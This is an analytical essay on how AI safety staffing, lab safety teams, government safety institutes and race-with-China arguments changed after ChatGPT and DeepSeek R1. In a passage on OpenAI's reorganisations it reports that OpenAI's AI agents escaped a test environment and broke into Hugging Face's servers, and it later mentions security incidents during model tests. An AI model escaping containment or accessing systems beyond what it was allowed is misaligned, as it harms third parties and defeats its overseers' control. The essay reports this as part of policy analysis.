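In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Sutskever never went back to work, and Kahn's sources said his absence left the team with no one influential enough to win arguments about chips. Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after the vote, though another said the problem had existed from the start.

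Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded their team and reassigned its remaining members. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They wanted rigorous testing of models under development and less emphasis on theoretical ways to make much more powerful models safe.

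### From 30 people to 16

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024, gave the best-known headcount. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety, and that only about 16 remained by August. He said people were "individually giving up" rather than leaving together.

Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 about a year later. (It also says that more than half of the AGI safety staff had left, but 14 out of 30 is just under half.) Combining the two sources gives a rough share of all staff:

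| | Before the departures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff | About 30 | About 16 |
| All staff | 770 | 1,700 |
| Share | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The number of AGI safety staff at OpenAI fell by nearly half, and their share of the company fell by about three-quarters. OpenAI would have needed 66 of them to keep the share at 3.9%. If it had increased the number to 50, the group would have grown by two-thirds, but its share would still have dropped to 2.9%.

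Kokotajlo gave his count in August, while the figure of 1,700 is from October. His count also depends on his memory and on his idea of who worked on AGI safety. It leaves out people who make current models safer, for example by stopping them from helping write malware, and OpenAI may have hired many more of these people. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company by then, but he acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

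Critics of the field would not see the fall as a loss. Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who think AI's threat to humanity is overhyped. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

Some of the people who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, went to Anthropic to work on safety, and that Sutskever started his own company. When researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, the field stays the same size, but someone who looked only at Anthropic would see growth and could easily attribute it to the latest model.

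### Reorganisations into 2026

OpenAI has gone on creating safety teams and breaking them up.

| Team | Dates | Known size | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 at the end | OpenAI reassigned them |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Unknown | The leader resigned and other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | OpenAI transferred them |
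| Preparedness | From October 2023; OpenAI denies closing it in July 2026 | Unknown | Nobody appears to have lost a job |

Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. He also gave limits on what he could publish as a reason for leaving. The Mission Alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so its seven members count only loosely as safety researchers. When OpenAI closed the team, its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

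In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, writes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained in a memo seen by WIRED that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety.

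Chen's argument is reasonable, because a separate team that first sees a model shortly before release has little chance to change it. The objection is that the person responsible for safety now also has research goals to meet, and may find it harder to delay a release. Staff numbers can't settle this, because a merger can make a safety team more or less influential without changing its size.

Outsiders can learn little from the word "disbanded", as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut it at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes the arrangement itself, in which separate senior staff are responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI,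 they and the person in charge of risks from self-improving AI all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The company could call this one team with several leaders, while a critic could call it several teams with nobody studying the risks as a whole.

OpenAI reportedly divided responsibility for safety among existing teams only weeks after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a serious incident might have been expected to lead to a bigger and more visible safety team. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The change does not show whether it spent more or less on safety afterwards.

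Several leaders also left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. These departures are better evidence of how stable the leadership was than of how many researchers worked under it.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he had been told the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did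 not give details.

Under OpenAI's separation agreements until May 2024, former employees could lose their shares in the company if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change the paperwork, but the threat may have stopped people who left earlier from explaining why. So a wave of public criticism after that date doesn't necessarily mean conditions inside the company had just become worse.

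Peters and Hogwood found that the US government replaced organisations about three times as often as it abolished them. OpenAI's record looks similar, since people and tasks usually moved elsewhere in the company. But government agencies normally have published budgets, so outsiders can check whether a successor got the same money, while OpenAI publishes nothing comparable for its safety teams.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

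Google DeepMind provides the best evidence of growth. In August 2024, Rohin Shah and two colleagues wrote that the company's main team working on existential risk had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team was then about 1.9 times as large as at the end of 2022 (1.39 × 1.37).

However, Shah and his colleagues gave percentages but no headcounts, and they gave no growth rate for the years before ChatGPT, so their figures can't show whether the team began growing faster. The team's share of staff is even harder to track. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, in April 2023. The merger added many people who did not work on safety, so the share would have fallen even if the safety team had stayed the same size.

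Anthropic gained some of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers in 2024, but there is no reliable count of its safety staff. Their number could have grown tenfold since 2021 while their share of the company's workforce fell, because Anthropic now also employs salespeople, product engineers and many others it did not need before it had a product.

Two other large companies broke up teams in the year after ChatGPT. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, but a reorganisation had already left it with about seven. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.

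Neither case proves that the company reduced its overall effort. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. A year later it put the total at more than 400. The loss of seven people is small compared with either total, although the 350 may include people who spend very little time on the subject.

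The Microsoft and Meta teams also worked mainly on problems such as bias and harm to users. Silva and Oduro would classify most of this work as ethics, so the cuts would barely affect a narrow count of AI safety staff. The cuts do show that excitement about AI can lead a company to move people from responsible AI to products, as Meta did.

### More words about safety

OpenAI wrote far more about safety after releasing ChatGPT. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles published on the company's website between its founding in December 2015 and July 2025. It counted related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", as one term.

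| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI's mentions of safety rose sixfold in 2023 and reached almost 11 times the 2022 level in 2024. That year, the company also closed two safety teams and, by Kokotajlo's count, lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. Its mentions of safety were therefore a misleading measure of its effort on AGI safety, which fell as they rose.

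By contrast, OpenAI used the word "alignment" less in 2023 than in 2022, even though it announced the Superalignment team in 2023. This may be because more of its articles were about products people could already use, and customers want to know whether a product is safe. More writing about product safety could reflect real work on it, such as testing a new image generator before its release.

The counts have other weaknesses. They are totals, so they rise if OpenAI publishes more or longer articles. The choice of 2022 as a starting point also matters, because 2024 had fewer than six times as many mentions of safety as 2019. Some words also have several meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, probably because it is also the technical term for the rule an AI agent follows to choose an action.

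### Anthropic delays its next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment.

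Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible fear of one, had caused the delay. This counts against the simplest theory, that labs act on safety only after something alarming happens, but it doesn't rule out that earlier events influenced the decision more gradually. Claude Mythos Preview had shown in April what Anthropic's models could do to computer security, and a stolen copy of a stronger model could be very dangerous. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in an essay that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions.

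But Amodei had worried about AI for much longer than that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he traces his work on its risks to 2016 and links to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote. The events of 2026 may have affected his timing more than his beliefs.

Staff counts would not show the delay, because a company can postpone training without hiring anyone. Anthropic may have enlarged its safety teams at the same time. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Like the creation of Superalignment, this would increase a lab's safety staff without adding anyone to the company, but here the researchers would change what they work on.

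The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. The effect is plausibly so small because other labs keep working and Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can test yet, and it covers only time. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of the weights.

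Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) compared it with the many years the group thinks it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

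## Government safety institutes founded after ChatGPT and GPT-4

Governments publish more about their spending than frontier labs do, so the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 are a better test of whether growth lasted. Britain promised £100 million less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and its institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2026. The American institute has received about $10 million a year, and the presidential order behind it lasted less than 15 months. Both institutes still exist under new names.

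### What the £100 million was for

UK ministers almost certainly had ChatGPT in mind when the government published the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* on 24 April 2023. It gives ChatGPT and Google's Bard as its examples of foundation models, which are large AI systems with many uses.

Safety was only one of their aims, though. They wanted "sovereign" British AI, hoped it would speed up medical diagnoses, and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple productivity growth. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak talked about growth and better-paid jobs. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, but mainly because people would then trust AI enough to use it. Counting all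 £100 million as safety funding would exaggerate the response in April 2023.

The government had first announced the taskforce on 13 March, in an update to its foreign and defence policy. That was one day before GPT-4's release and nine days before the pause letter, so neither could have prompted the decision to create it. ChatGPT, released 15 weeks earlier, could have prompted it, but Britain was already spending heavily on AI for economic reasons. The budget that month included about £900 million for a supercomputer and other computing for AI researchers.

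Before ChatGPT, Britain's National AI Strategy of September 2021 said that the government took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously, but it did not set up a body to test for that risk. ChatGPT probably explains why Britain set up the taskforce in 2023 rather than several years later.

Over the next few months, the government's emphasis moved from adoption to safety. In June it put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still began with economic opportunity, but added that Britain owed it to future generations to make sure AI developed safely. When he announced a permanent institute in October, he quoted the extinction statement from May.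 GPT-4 and the public warnings therefore seem to have changed the taskforce's purpose, although ChatGPT better explains why the government created it.

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious harm, but it did not commit any of them to spend money. Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The team had already changed its name in September, from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce, so a count of new organisations by name would include it three times in one year.

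Labour kept the institute after defeating Sunak's Conservatives in the general election of July 2024. In February 2025, days after a summit in Paris where governments talked mostly about investment, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute.

In a statement on the UK Parliament website, Kyle said the new name better described what the team had always done. He said its work was about serious risks with security implications and did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Critics could reasonably see the new name as an attempt to please the new American government, which disliked the word "safety". But Kyle did not drop the risks that most worry AI safety researchers. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute*, he warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing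 them.

The renaming seems to have changed little of this work. The AI Security Institute says it still tests leading models before release, and that it supports outside research with more than £15 million in grants. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The institute's growth is easier to track by staff numbers than by funding, because ministers have mostly announced lump sums without saying how much it would spend each year.

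| Year | Britain: money announced | Britain: technical staff | United States: yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million to start the taskforce | | |
| 2024 | | More than 30 in May | $10 million |
| 2025 | | | $10 million |
| 2026 | An additional £120 million | More than 100 by March | $10 million to $11 million |
| 2027 | | | $28 million requested |

(American budget years begin in October of the year before.)

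Technical staff at the British institute more than tripled in about two years. McAleese probably missed some of them, since he counted only 85 people at the British, EU and American bodies combined.

Some estimates overstate the institute's wider effect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit an "ecosystem" around the institute and the Bletchley summit with creating 12,500 jobs in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems work as they should. That is more than 11 times the number of people McAleese found in AI safety worldwide. Two of the organisations they name, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the technology firm Faculty, were founded years before the summit. Most of these jobs are probably neither in AI safety as the field understands it nor a result of the summit.

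### The American institute

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, the order required companies to tell the government about safety tests of their largest new models. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute that week and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods.

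The order came 11 months after ChatGPT and seven months after GPT-4, about as long as one would expect a government to take. But NIST was working on AI risk before either release. Through a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress had told it to write guidelines on AI risk, which it published in January 2023. So the United States would probably have had some public work on AI safety without ChatGPT, though perhaps no separate institute.

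Congress gave the institute very little money. At 2023 exchange rates, Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million, more than 12 times the institute's annual budget. This comparison overstates the gap, because the British money was initial funding for several purposes over several years, but even £25 million a year would have been three times the American budget.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to help American companies, look for demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and examine AI systems from rival countries.

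The American institute lost its original purpose and much of its political support, but its budget was apparently cut only by inflation. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on Granted AI's company blog and so a weak source, puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at $10 million, the same as in 2024 and 2025. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks Congress for more, also gives $10 million for 2026. However, the agreement in Congress allowed only "up to" that amount, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*.

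Trump's officials have since asked for more funding for CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that it could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14%. As of June, Congress had not approved the request.

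The request heavily emphasized the AI race. Gates and Szakal list faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance" among its purposes, as well as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Part of the extra $17 million would therefore fund work outside most definitions of AI safety.

### The EU's AI Office and the international network

The European Union made its main decision 19 months before ChatGPT's release, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Governments were already discussing rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. ChatGPT made those rules much more important in the final negotiations, and the law, which took effect in August 2024, places special duties on developers of the most capable models. The Commission set up its AI Office early that year to enforce them. The office can demand information from developers, and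 the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Neither the British nor the American institute has comparable powers.

Other governments copied the British idea. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, including France and Japan. That may be slightly too high. They cite an announcement that ten countries, including Britain, and the EU had agreed in May 2024 to form a network, but not all of them had an institute. The network first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 it too dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members share methods and test models together, but the network does not pay for the national institutes, so the number of member countries is a poor measure of how much safety work any of them does.

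### Why the British institute did better

Neither institute had its own law, so the law can't explain much of the difference between them. The British institute was part of an ordinary department, and the Commerce Department had created the American one to help carry out Biden's order. Trump could revoke the order in a day, but the department could still run an office for testing AI, which helps explain how Lutnick could rename the institute and keep it going. A law might have protected its purpose better. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wants to write CAISI into law and thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026 (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), gives CAISI its own section but is not law.

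Party politics is a better explanation. Both countries changed government within nine months of each other, but only the Republicans had campaigned against their predecessor's AI policy. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal Biden's order. Labour went further than Sunak had, promising in its manifesto to set binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour therefore had no reason to close an institute that could help it write those rules, which it has not yet passed.

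Money and staff probably helped too. The British institute had hired more than 30 technical people before the election, so the new ministers inherited a working team that could tell them what the latest models could do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting talented people despite paying less than companies. But good staff are partly a result of political support, since few researchers would leave a lab for an institute that might soon close.

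Britain also has less to lose from testing. Most of the leading labs are American, so an American president may worry that putting demands on them will hold back the national industry. The British institute is one of the few ways a prime minister can influence companies based abroad. Two countries are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, but party politics best explains why the American institute's purpose changed in 2025 while the British institute's stayed much the same.

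The British institute had a harder year in 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up its parent department, DSIT. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, gave up her full-time role for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

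A more serious problem that month was access to models. The White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute got its access back after 17 days, but it has no legal power to make companies share models. If they stopped, even a large budget would be of limited use for testing.

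### Funded bodies and promises in late 2026

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for the institute. That is almost 15 times CAISI's current yearly budget, or nearly four times per year if Britain spreads the money over four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to recent security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, so incidents may have influenced this funding more than a display of capability did.

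In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office mentions another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Counting all of it as AI safety funding would overstate the institute's new funding about fourfold. The Treasury's package also includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their own models, so companies would provide more of its stated resources than the government.

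American politicians have announced more than they have funded. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in early October to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force was part of a wider change in American policy after Claude Mythos Preview.

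The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules. Members also plan a system for labs to warn the government about hacks, breaches and other problems. The force's leaders are senior officials with other jobs, such as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. These leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate late reports of incidents, but the accord that company heads signed in September is, in Trump's words, only "morally binding".

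| Body or proposal | What it is | Known public money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Working institute | An additional £120 million |
| CAISI | Working institute | About $11 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Working regulator | Part of the Commission's budget |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Planned laboratory | £100 million promised |
| Super Intelligence Force | Committee of officials | None announced |
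| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by companies | None |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed international agreement | None |

Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, and hopes to agree it while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. He wants governments to agree that:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
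- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

His reasons came partly from the institute. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, Burnham reads from a letter he had just received, in which the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The release of ChatGPT helped lead to the institute's creation, and three years later its staff were getting a prime minister's attention without another famous release. This is one way a single shock can keep affecting policy long after the news coverage has faded.

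The compact could still fail. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. The White House had tried to limit British access to American models two months before. Waiting for an agreement would also delay a dedicated AI law, because Burnham wants the agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, the institute will keep depending on the labs' goodwill.

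## DeepSeek R1, reasoning models and the argument from competition

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American politicians and AI companies mostly took it as a reason to build AI faster. But they had described AI as a race with China for years, and the Trump administration changed course on AI before most Americans had heard of R1. The safety work that grew in China after R1's release had also begun before it.

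### What R1 was and what it cost

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 how much this helps with mathematics and coding, but it kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1's training method and let users read the model's reasoning.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built R1 from V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December 2024. The company first made a version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for setting out its working in the required format. Nobody gave it examples of good reasoning, yet it began to reflect on its steps and try other approaches. Its output also mixed languages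 and was hard to read, so for R1 DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on worked examples.

R1 performed about as well as o1, and anyone could download it and build on it for free. It came from a Chinese company despite American limits on chip exports, and it seemed to have cost very little. The $5.6 million that many people believed it cost was the figure for V3, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports, and R1's training cost extra. DeepSeek published the computing time for R1 only in September 2025, in a revised version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The costs below use $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek had assumed for V3.

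| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $203,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Preparing worked examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2.94 million | $5.9 million |

Even the $5.9 million figure leaves out salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments, such as DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model. It is roughly what the computing would cost someone who already knew what to do. Comparing it with another company's whole research budget makes DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was.

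### January and February 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Machine learning specialists noticed at once, but the public reaction peaked a week later, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost about 17% of its market value that day, or nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that cheaper models would need fewer chips.

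The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", the same comparison that two Chinese professors had made about AlphaGo. President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

Trump had already made his main decisions on AI before the market panic. He revoked Biden's executive order on the day R1 came out, and the next day he backed a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres. On 23 January he told officials to write an AI Action Plan to secure American dominance. Most of this must have been in preparation before R1's release.

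R1 did give companies new arguments, both for less regulation and for more safety testing, when the White House asked for comments on the plan. In March, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws. Anthropic pointed to its finding that R1 would answer most questions about biological weapons, and wanted the government to be able to check models quickly for such dangers. It also asked for tighter limits on chip exports, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

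Governments held their third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) treats the line as a sign of the new American priorities. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain complained that the statement said too little about national security and how the world should govern AI.

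The Paris summit's emphasis on investment was not a reaction to R1 either. France had already chosen the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds an earlier sign of the change at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments added innovation to an agenda that had been about safety.

### An older argument

The best test of R1's effect on race framing would be to count race language in speeches or news articles before and after January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a count that spans the release. The closest is *Mainframes*, from Georgetown's CSET, which examined more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019. It found that the number of articles presenting AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI shrank. A simple count of race language after R1 could also mislead, because coverage of AI was growing anyway.

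Other evidence suggests that politicians adopted the race argument well before R1. In 2016, Senator Ted Cruz warned about losing leadership in AI to China, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). By 2023, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had traced how the argument went from an occasional talking point to an established position in government, the military and industry. Five days before R1 came out, Joe Biden said in his farewell address that "America — not China" must lead the world in AI.

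A year after R1's release, Representative Blake Moore told a House hearing that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace", and worried that it was replacing a strategy. Roll Call gives examples of such talk but no counts, so it can't show how much of the talk was new. R1 probably did more to make the race look close than to spread the idea of a race.

Politicians have used the race to justify very different policies. Republicans have cited it to support lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Democrats have cited it to support stricter chip controls. Politicians can also raise it alongside fears about safety. At a June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip of a rogue AI army from *The Matrix*, then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025).

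The argument from competition can delay a safety measure without stopping it. In May 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI because it might weaken America's lead over China. Less than two weeks later, he signed a similar order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

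### Why a warning might not slow a race

Supporters of the race argument say that if a rival will build dangerous AI anyway, holding back only means losing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this into a mathematical model. Two countries are close to AGI. The one that deploys it first (the leader) gets most of the benefit if the AI is safe, and if it isn't, both countries suffer the same disaster:

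Leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and S is the follower's share of the value. D is the cost of a disaster to each country, and I is the leader's investment. Each country compares going first with letting the other go first. Because (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs, it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

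Leader's payoff − follower's payoff = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Going first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose AGI is worth 50, requires an investment of 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The expected payoffs are:

| Cost of disaster to each country | Go first | Rival goes first | Neither deploys |
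|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| 400 | −50 | −80 | 0 |

In both rows, leading is better than following by a margin of 30, even though the leader expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". If a disaster would do 200 in damage, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. At 400 it extends to 112.5, so countries race against their own interests in more situations when the potential disaster is worse.

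Tan's comparison omits the last column, which shows how much the result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy. Both countries would do better if neither deployed. D cancels only if the rival would deploy at the same time and just as dangerously. If the rival would wait another year, safety research would continue in the meantime, π would rise, and a country that cared about the disaster would also have a reason to wait.

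Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 model for the think tank RAND. In the model, both countries choose between racing and cooperating at the start, and cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the race has already begun. But the American and Chinese governments are still talking, and they discussed AI during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #82*).

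Two other assumptions matter a lot:

- **The winner takes nearly everything.** If the follower got 40% of the value, AGI would have to be worth 62.5 instead of 12.5 before going first paid. At 50%, it would never pay. R1 is some evidence against this assumption, since DeepSeek caught up with o1 within months. Tan's answer is that AGI could improve itself and give the leader a permanent advantage.
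- **Both countries are equally careful.** If one thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, a disaster cost of 200 adds 20 to its gain from going first (200 × 0.1). Fear of disaster then makes it hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By the same formula, a country that thought its rival more careful would be readier to wait.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make developers forfeit a large deposit for deploying AI without a safety certificate, or guarantee the follower a share of the benefits. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, the follower would need about 44% of the benefits for deployment to be delayed until it was worthwhile for the two countries together.

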